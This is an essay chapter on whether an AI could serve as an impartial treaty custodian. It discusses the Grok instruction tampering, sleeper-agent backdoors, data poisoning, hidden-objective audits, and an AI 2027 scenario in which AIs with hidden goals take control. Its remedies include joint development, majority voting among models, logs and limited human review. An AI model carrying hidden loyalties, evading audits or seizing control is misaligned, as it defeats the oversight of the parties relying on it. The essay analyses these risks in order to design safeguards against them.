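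### One change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that on 14 May somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's normal review, and told it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not publicly name the person responsible.

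Something similar had happened in February, when users asked Grok about its instructions and found one to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. These measures are sensible, and the operator of a treaty custodian could adopt all of them. Publication would help only if the states could confirm that the AI was running the published instructions.

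The incident supports both sides of the argument about capture. Someone inside one company changed what a chatbot told a huge audience, which would have been much harder to do with a thousand human employees. But outsiders caught it within about a day, because the change was clumsy and millions of people could see the results. An instruction to give one state's experts slightly more weight would not have produced such strange answers, and a custodian that decides one serious dispute in a decade would have very few users to notice the change.

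### Loyalties hidden in the weights

A preference trained into an AI's weights is much harder to find than one written in its instructions, which anybody with access can read. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of secret loyalties, hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group. A few senior people at a developer, or conceivably just one, might put such a loyalty into models that governments and armies then adopt. If those models helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

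Researchers have created simpler hidden behaviours to study the problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on examples designed to provoke the behaviour seemed to teach them to hide it better.

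An outsider may not need to corrupt any employee. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 altered training documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. The behaviour was trivial: the models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. A lasting bias towards one country in treaty disputes would be much harder to plant.

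There is also evidence that inspection can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Parties to a treaty should therefore insist on more access than an ordinary customer gets.

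But the teams knew there was something to find, and the hidden goal affected the model's behaviour in many ordinary conversations. A hidden loyalty that affected only a model's rulings about its developer's home country would leave fewer traces. Someone who built it to survive an inspection could also test it beforehand against the inspectors' known methods.

*AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) describes an extreme version of this worry. In one of the scenario's two endings, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty for their governments. The two countries agree to build a joint AI, Consensus-1, that will enforce the peace and run on chips designed to reveal tampering. Neither government realises that its own AI has been pursuing other goals. The two AI systems design Consensus-1 to serve those goals, and people eventually lose control of the world to it.

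The scenario is a useful thought experiment because nobody has to tamper with Consensus-1 after it starts work, though as fiction it is not evidence about what AI systems will do. The chips could work perfectly and both governments could confirm that the approved program was running, because the hidden loyalty was already in the program they approved. Real parties would probably use AI models to examine the custodian's weights and test its rulings. Those models would become a ninth control point, and they might share the custodian's hidden loyalty if they came from the same developer.

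### Companies that write their own constitutions

Even an honest developer has to decide what its model should do when rules conflict. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its models, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, has argued that a constitution written by a company for its own AI lacks much of what makes a political constitution work. A political constitution divides power and lets somebody other than the ruler decide whether the ruler has broken it. A company can write its model's principles, interpret them, train the model on them and amend them without anyone else's consent.

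Hall's argument does not depend on the company having bad intentions. The company's principles might be excellent, and customers and journalists can criticise it if it weakens them. But the problem is again time inconsistency, because a company that sincerely promises an impartial model today can still change its principles in five years, when it may face bankruptcy, a new owner or a demanding government.

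For a treaty custodian, the two states could write the principles themselves and require both signatures for any amendment. This would deal with much of the objection, but the developer would still have to train the AI to follow the principles. If the principles required the AI to resolve doubts in favour of the purpose of the cap, thousands of training examples would determine what it treated as a doubt. The developer's staff, or models working for them, would write or choose those examples. Two developers could follow the same text faithfully and produce custodians that disagreed about whether four linked training runs counted as one.

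### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in the United States about a developer's continuing power over its models has gone to court. Anthropic allowed national security agencies to use its Claude models but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to require contracts that permitted any lawful use, and in February Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

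On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). At the hearing, the judges had asked whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's systems justified the designation, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

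Anthropic says the government is shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration. Its lawyer told the court that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it says the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

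In August, a federal court in California reached the opposite result on a separate designation under a different statute. It blocked that designation, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government maintains that the California decision does not apply to the other designation because the two were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

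On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, and the court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

The majority held that the department had enough support for its judgment about risk. This is a much weaker conclusion than finding that Anthropic had tampered with a model or intended to. It is still awkward for anyone proposing an AI custodian, because if a government can reasonably distrust a domestic company's influence, a foreign rival has far more reason to distrust it.

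Governments can also put pressure on developers. The dispute began because a government wanted a developer to remove limits on what its AI could do, and a custodian consists largely of such limits. A government that can exclude a company from federal work can press it hard, even though the company refused in this case. Removing the developer's influence would not make the AI independent either, because whoever ran the servers could still change its instructions. The parties have to guard against the developer and its government together.

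Governments have secretly controlled a supposedly neutral supplier before. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970, the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought it and had some of its machines weakened so that they could read the messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the Americans stayed until 2018. Some customers had suspicions, and Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but journalists did not reveal the full story of the ownership until 2020.

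### Fifteen judges or two engineers

Optimists and pessimists agree that capturing an AI custodian would require corrupting only a few people, but they disagree about whether inspection can make up for that. Optimists argue that capture will shrink when an AI takes over, because inspectors can concentrate on a few known control points and software can keep better records than people do. Pessimists argue that capture will get worse, because the control points are hidden and anyone who controls one can affect every decision.

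In the earlier example, a majority of the fifteen judges cost $3.2 million, with about a 17 per cent chance that every bribe stayed secret. Suppose that two engineers together can change the AI's instructions, and that each has the same $400,000 price and one-in-five risk of exposure as a judge. The briber pays $800,000, and the chance that both bribes stay secret is

0.8² = 0.64, or 64 per cent

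Without inspection, the AI is much easier to capture than the court. Now suppose the parties check the instructions before every ruling and catch 95 per cent of unauthorised changes. The briber's chance of success falls to

0.64 × 0.05 = 0.032, or about 3 per cent

The optimists are right about any control point that the parties can check this well. But the briber can choose another, so the arrangement's security depends on its worst-guarded point. If two engineers could bias the model in training instead, and tests caught only 10 per cent of such biases, he would succeed with a probability of 0.64 × 0.9, or about 58 per cent. Better checks on the instructions would not reduce that figure. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rate for hidden loyalties.

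A captured model is also worth more to the briber than a captured judge, because a judge hears a limited number of cases, whereas one model might serve under dozens of treaties. If each biased ruling had a 2 per cent chance of exposing the bias, the model would give 50 of them, on average, by the time anybody found out. The optimists can answer that 50 rulings give an investigator plenty to work with, since all of them could be rerun with the names swapped. That is a good answer for a custodian that rules often, but it doesn't help much with the training cap, where the first biased ruling may be the only one that matters.

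Involving fewer people also makes leaks less likely. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in any year. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it within a year is about 64 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent if three people know. Horizon became a public scandal partly because a former engineer was willing to speak, while Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for decades by telling very few people.

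On the other hand, the people at the control points are easier to investigate than the AI. Prosecutors can search an engineer's bank records, question her colleagues and offer her a lighter sentence for naming whoever paid her. Investigators in Albania did not need new methods to look into AKSHI. If capture moves from judges to engineers, much of what countries have learned about policing corruption still applies, as long as someone knows which engineers to watch.

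The investigators also need the power to punish. When a private company bribes an engineer, her own country will often be willing to prosecute her, and the developer may face a large bill for damages. But a government can order a developer on its territory to cooperate and forbid the company to tell anyone. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. An engineer who obeyed such an order would be following her own country's law, and would be more likely to go to prison for refusing than for complying.

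The judges in an international court can come from fifteen countries, so no single government can give orders to a majority of them. But only a few countries have developers capable of building a strong AI custodian, and those countries may well be the parties to a treaty between rival AI powers. One of those governments could then order its own laboratories to bias the AI.

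## Can the arrangement around the AI make it answerable?

If a government can order its own laboratories to bias the AI, choosing an honest developer is not enough. The parties would need an arrangement in which no single government, company or official could bias a ruling without someone else noticing and being able to stop it. Several designs partly achieve this, though each gives power to people who did not have it before.

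### Building the AI together

The two states could develop the AI together. Engineers from both would choose the training data, write the principles and run the training in one building, and each team could inspect the other's work. This would protect the training stage, which the states cannot verify from a sealed processor's signature.

The teams could also record the data, the training program and the random numbers it used, so that each state could rerun part of the training on identical machines at home and compare the resulting weights with the official ones. A match shows that the recorded data and program produced this model, but not that they were harmless. If a few hundred of the billions of documents in the data were doctored, both countries would train on them and the weights would still match.

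In joint development, each state would see how its rival trains a strong model, and could use those secrets to build the systems that the treaty is supposed to limit. The cap is also a problem, because if it applies to the joint project, the custodian can be no larger than the models it polices, and if it doesn't, the two governments will jointly own a model larger than any laboratory may build. Retraining a published model together would reveal fewer secrets, but both states would then have to trust whoever trained the original.

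Control would pass to the joint team, and within that team to the better engineers. Inspection protects a state only against tricks its own inspectors can recognise, so a state whose laboratories lag two years behind might approve a model it does not really understand.

### Why rivals struggle to agree on a chip

The parties also need to know that the model they approved is the one giving the rulings. A signature from a sealed processor would confirm this, but it is only as trustworthy as whoever designs and makes the processor.

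Arms inspectors faced a similar problem with warheads. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors stood watch outside a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked because missiles are large and have to leave through a gate. Confirming that a closed container held a real warhead was harder, because the instrument had to measure something secret. The host feared that a foreign instrument would record the warhead's design, and the inspectors feared that the host would rig its own instrument. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts worked on devices that would give only a yes-or-no answer, but the governments never put them into use.

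A chip raises both fears and is harder to examine than a radiation detector. In 2013, researchers showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of some of its silicon. A normal inspection would miss this because it adds no component and leaves the layout unchanged. Engineers have no accepted method for proving that a chip lacks hidden functions. If State A's industry makes the custodian's processor, State B has to trust that nobody in State A kept a copy of the secret key. State A would have the same worry about a processor made in State B.

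The states might not need a shared chip. An optical splitter is a piece of glass that copies the light in a cable, and it contains no electronics for either side to tamper with. If the meter readings passed through one, each state's computer could receive the same file. Each state would then run the approved model on chips it trusted, and the bank would pay only if both machines produced the same ruling.

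The custodian rules so rarely that the states could check every ruling in this way. The data centres it watches do too much work to check in full, so inspectors would pick jobs at random and rerun them. If the inspectors find no cheating in n random checks, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/n of the work breaks the rules. With 300 clean checks, that limit is about 1 per cent. In a very large data centre, even 1 per cent of the work might be enough for a forbidden training run, so the inspectors would probably want thousands of checks.

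If the states use separate machines, the same model may not give exactly the same answer on each, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The states would have to decide beforehand which differences to ignore. A state that expected to lose could also make its own machine give a different answer. A neutral referee would then have to rerun the case on a third machine, and would therefore decide every contested ruling.

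### Three custodians and a vote

The parties could appoint three AI custodians from three developers and follow the majority. Suppose each errs in 5 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong, plus the chance that all three are, is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725 per cent

The vote makes wrong rulings about seven times rarer. But if the three models always err on the same cases, the majority is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the parties have paid for two extra models without any benefit.

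Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, when random choice would have produced a third. Models from the same company agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across different companies and designs. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

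The pattern holds for legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but voting did not reliably select it.

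Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how much independent opinion a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of effective votes is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

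On the main set of questions, r was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose members' errors stay positively correlated. By Kohli's measure, the human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the set of questions.

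Agreement among all nine models was also less reassuring than it looks. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. People also disagree on some of the questions, so a few of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Treaty disputes are likely to raise many such questions.

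AI models resemble each other even more closely in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The table applies these figures to the three custodians under the assumption that in some share of cases the models are either all right or all wrong, and that in the rest they err independently. That share then equals the correlation.

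| Correlation between errors | Wrong majority rulings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725% |
| 0.39, as in Kohli's panel | 2.4% |
| 0.77, as in the forecasting study | 4.0% |
| 1 | 5% |

These correlations were measured on other tasks and on weaker models than the parties would appoint, so the middle rows are only a rough guide. Newer models will make fewer errors, but the findings of Kim and colleagues give no reason to expect the remaining errors to be more independent.

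Voting is more useful against bribery. In the earlier example, a briber who paid two engineers to bias one model in training succeeded about 58 per cent of the time. To control a vote among three models, he would have to succeed at two developers, which doubles his cost to $1.6 million and cuts his chance of success to about 33 per cent. A government can give orders to its own laboratories but not to the other side's. Voting would not help against false meter readings, which would corrupt the input to all three models.

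If two states each supply one model and each model tends to favour its own state, the third model casts the deciding vote. Whoever chooses that model, or governs the country where its developer works, then has most of the power that the vote was meant to spread.

### Two ways to read a treaty

Three models can't vote sensibly on whether four linked training runs count as one unless the states have told them how to read the text of the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* offers two ways to provide this guidance. It proposes them for agents that keep their own conduct within a treaty, but a custodian would need the same guidance.

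Under the ordinary route, the AI applies Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work. The United States never ratified it but accepts its rules of interpretation as customary law. An interpreter reads the treaty in good faith and gives the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in view of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning is still obscure, or the result absurd, the interpreter may consult the records of the negotiations.

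These steps can give different answers. Four runs that produce four sets of weights look like four models in ordinary language. If the laboratory means to merge them, the purpose of the cap suggests counting them as one, and international lawyers generally prefer a reading that lets a treaty have its intended effect. But if laboratories in both countries have openly split their runs for five years and neither government has objected, that practice supports counting four.

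A capable model can probably reason through all this. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts more difficulty in establishing the facts, because evidence of what states have done is scattered and takes time to collect. The AI would also need regular retraining or an up-to-date database of the parties' later agreements. Whoever runs that database would have considerable influence, because the AI cannot weigh a protest that is missing from it.

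Under the special route, the states write their own rules of interpretation, which displace the general ones, and attach an arbitral or judicial body to the treaty. They can also write a much longer treaty, because an AI can search a document too long for diplomats to read in full. The treaty could set different duties for individual data centres, rank its clauses in case they conflict, and address foreseeable tricks. For example, it could count several training runs as one if the laboratory later combines their weights. The paper acknowledges that states often lack the time or the agreement to negotiate so much detail, and that a longer text has more room for contradictions.

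An agent that only restrains itself can use its own interpretation as an internal check that binds nobody else. A custodian's interpretation takes $10 billion from somebody, so the special route, with a body that can overrule the AI, suits a custodian much better. *Treaty-Following AI* would let independent human experts make the final decision on interpretation.

The paper also describes how review could fail. An AI may become so good at legal argument that its reviewers cannot spot its bad arguments. Lawyers from different specialisms tend to favour different rules, so the choice of reviewers partly decides the outcome. Reviewers who use similar AI tools to form their own opinions may repeat the model's reading and give it more authority.

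### The arbitrator who signs the draft

A system already in commercial use combines an AI that drafts rulings with a person who answers for them. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced it on 3 November. The association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, at first limited the system to construction cases with two parties and no live testimony. It had trained the system on its own past rulings, which numbered more than 1,500 according to *AI arbitrators*, a note on the launch by the law firm Travers Smith.

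Both sides submit their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and each side can correct the summary of its case. The AI then analyses the main issues, a human arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues it in their own name.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent to its use. The American Arbitration Association now offers it for commercial cases as well, and its *AI Arbitrator* page cites early results of 20 to 25 per cent faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35 per cent. The association was already advertising similar figures when Quinn Emanuel recorded no awards, so they may rest on few finished cases. They also do not measure whether the rulings were right.

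Parties to a treaty would most want to know how often the arbitrator changes the AI's decision. The two sides in a case never see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the issues, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rethought the case or read the draft quickly and signed. Travers Smith expected parties to ask whether human review had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision.

Courts have begun to face the same difficulty. In the American case *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but a federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation. A Canadian court did set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious error,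 such as an invented citation.

The signature matters under American law. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) doubts that courts would enforce an award that no human had approved. Another points out that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. If someone signs an AI's award without checking it carefully, a mistake could therefore become binding, and the loser would have almost no way to challenge it.

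A treaty's appeal panel could avoid some of this by reaching its own view before it sees the AI's ruling, then publishing both. The states would learn how often the two differ, and a panel that always agreed with the AI would at least have done so independently. This costs more and takes longer than reviewing a draft. It also returns the final decision to a few people who have to be appointed, and a state can block appointments, as one did at the World Trade Organization until the appeals bench was empty.

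### Narrow powers, end dates and logs

An AI that makes fewer decisions leaves fewer to correct. The states could let it compare readings, flag anomalies and propose rulings, but give it no control over the deposits. This would limit the damage from a hidden loyalty. However, two governments that distrust each other would then have to agree on whether to act on each proposal, which is the problem they appointed a custodian to solve.

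They could also give the AI a fixed term. An end date forces a fresh inspection even if nobody has complained, and the states don't have to argue over whether the old model deserves dismissal. But even when disputes are rare, a biased AI may do harm before its term ends. If serious disputes arise at random about once in ten years, a biased AI with a five-year term has a 39 per cent chance of ruling on at least one.

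Since either state could refuse to renew the AI's term, the treaty should specify what happens if one does, and the default shouldn't reward the state that refused. If the deposits were returned when the term ended, a state planning to cheat could just wait until it had its deposit back. It would gain much less by refusing if the deposits stayed in escrow while a human panel took over. The people on that panel would then hold power whenever the governments disagreed about renewal.

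Public logs would help expose unannounced alterations. The operator could publish a fingerprint of each instruction, reading and ruling, and each entry would also contain the fingerprint of the one before. Anyone who later changed or deleted an entry would break the chain, and outsiders could see the break without learning what the entry said. The full contents could go to the commission at once and to the public after some years.

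Publishing everything immediately would reveal laboratory secrets and show cheats how the AI reasons. Even complete logs record only what passes through the system, so they would show no trace of an engineer who biased the training before the first entry or a technician who moved a meter. Logs also don't change who has control, because a reader who finds something wrong can only tell somebody with the power to act.

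### A council instead of an AI

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI would not make an AI the custodian at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than people. An Executive Council, initially of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate compliance checks.

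The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This middle band makes it much harder to evade the limit by splitting a run. If a laboratory carried out four linked runs, each using a third of the permitted maximum, inspectors could see all four from the start. The laboratory would have to split a run at the limit into about a hundred pieces to get below the monitoring threshold. Better drafting would remove some of the disputes that a custodian would otherwise have to judge.

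People would do most of the checking. Governments would trace chips through the supply chain, watch electricity use, inspect at short notice, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The United States and China would each keep their own means of verification, so neither would have to accept the other's findings or a machine's. Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans and could extend to disrupting a forbidden project.

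Choosing humans fits Scher and colleagues' argument that nobody can yet say with certainty why an AI made a particular decision or how it will act in situations unlike its training. Anyone who accepts this argument has little reason to trust an AI with the treaty meant to contain AI.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would risk leaking sensitive information, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and give up America's lead. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. Another weakness, as far as commitment is concerned, is that in a council of two, no majority can find against a member without that member's own vote. If one power breaks the agreement, the other has its evidence, sanctions and threats, roughly what it would have had without a custodian. Adding members would help with deadlock, but the draft keeps the council small so it can respond quickly.

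### Suspending the AI without directing it

The parties wanted an AI because officials can be bribed or frightened. Yet these arrangements bring officials back as joint engineers, referees, appeal judges and council members. If two members of a three-person panel can reverse a ruling, a briber who has given up on corrupting the model can bribe those two instead, for a total of $800,000 at the earlier prices. The effort spent on securing the AI would then have been wasted.

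Defenders of human oversight can reply that stopping a decision is a different power from making one. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, cancels judgments that misapply the law and usually sends the case to another court instead of deciding it. A commission with a similar power could suspend the AI's ruling, point out an error and order a new hearing. It could not tell the AI what to conclude, but it would still count as a forum on Bovens's definition.

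Suppose that, in the running example, the AI has correctly cleared State A, and State B bribes the commission. The commission can delay the result, but it cannot declare a breach, so State B does not get the deposit. A panel with full powers could have handed over all $10 billion. The reply works well against a state that wants to steal a deposit through the commission.

It works only if the commission cannot keep asking. A model's output varies, and an AI that clears State A in 90 per cent of runs will find a breach in the other 10. If the commission may order ten new hearings and stop when it likes the answer, the chance of at least one finding of breach is

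1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65 per cent

With a single rehearing, the chance is 10 per cent. It would fall close to zero if the treaty fixed in advance a large number of runs and the share of them that must find a breach. The treaty also has to limit what the commission may say when it sends a case back. The commission could say "Meter 14 was faulty between March and May", which corrects the record, but not "Treat linked runs as one", which decides the case.

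In the reverse case, State A has cheated, the AI has found the breach, and State A bribes the commission to suspend the ruling. State A keeps its claim to the $10 billion as long as the suspension lasts, so an unlimited power to suspend would amount to a power to acquit.

A time limit makes that power much less valuable. If a suspension lapses after 90 days and nobody can repeat it, State A gains only the use of its money for that period. At 5 per cent a year, this comes to

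$10 billion × 0.05 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $123 million

That is about an eightieth of the value of a full reversal, but still hundreds of times the price of an official. The delay might be worth far more than the interest if State A's laboratory could finish the forbidden run in those 90 days. A suspension should therefore freeze the payment but keep any duty to stop training in force.

The hardest case for the reply is one where State A has kept its promise, a meter was mislabelled, and an honest commission sends the case back with an explanation of the mistake. Models sometimes repeat an error after someone has explained it to them, as the experiment with the misleading variable names showed. If the AI finds a breach again and the suspension runs out, State A loses $10 billion even though every human involved knows the ruling is wrong. There is little to gain from capturing a commission that can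 never overrule the AI, but such a commission also can't do the main thing State A needs, which is to overturn a mistaken ruling.

The states could let the commission cancel a penalty but never impose one. This would protect State A from an obvious mistake, and State B still could not use the commission to take money. But a guilty state might escape its penalty by capturing the commission. If State A thought it had a 30 per cent chance of doing so, a $10 billion deposit would deter it only as much as a certain loss of $7 billion. The states would have to raise the deposit to about $14.3 billion to restore the original deterrent.

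Cancelling a ruling can also shape later ones. If the commission cancels every penalty that rests on counting linked runs together, laboratories will soon treat splitting a run as legal. The commission would have changed the treaty without giving the AI an order. The states could allow the commission to cancel a penalty only for errors of fact, and send disputes over the treaty's meaning to its adjudicating body, whose answers would apply only to future cases. A briber would find it harder to judge what such an answer was worth to him, because it might count against his own laboratories in a later case.

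Finally, the commission that can suspend the AI should have no part in choosing the AI's successor. Otherwise, it could threaten to replace the developer and operator after an unwelcome ruling, and so direct the AI through them without formally exceeding its power to suspend.
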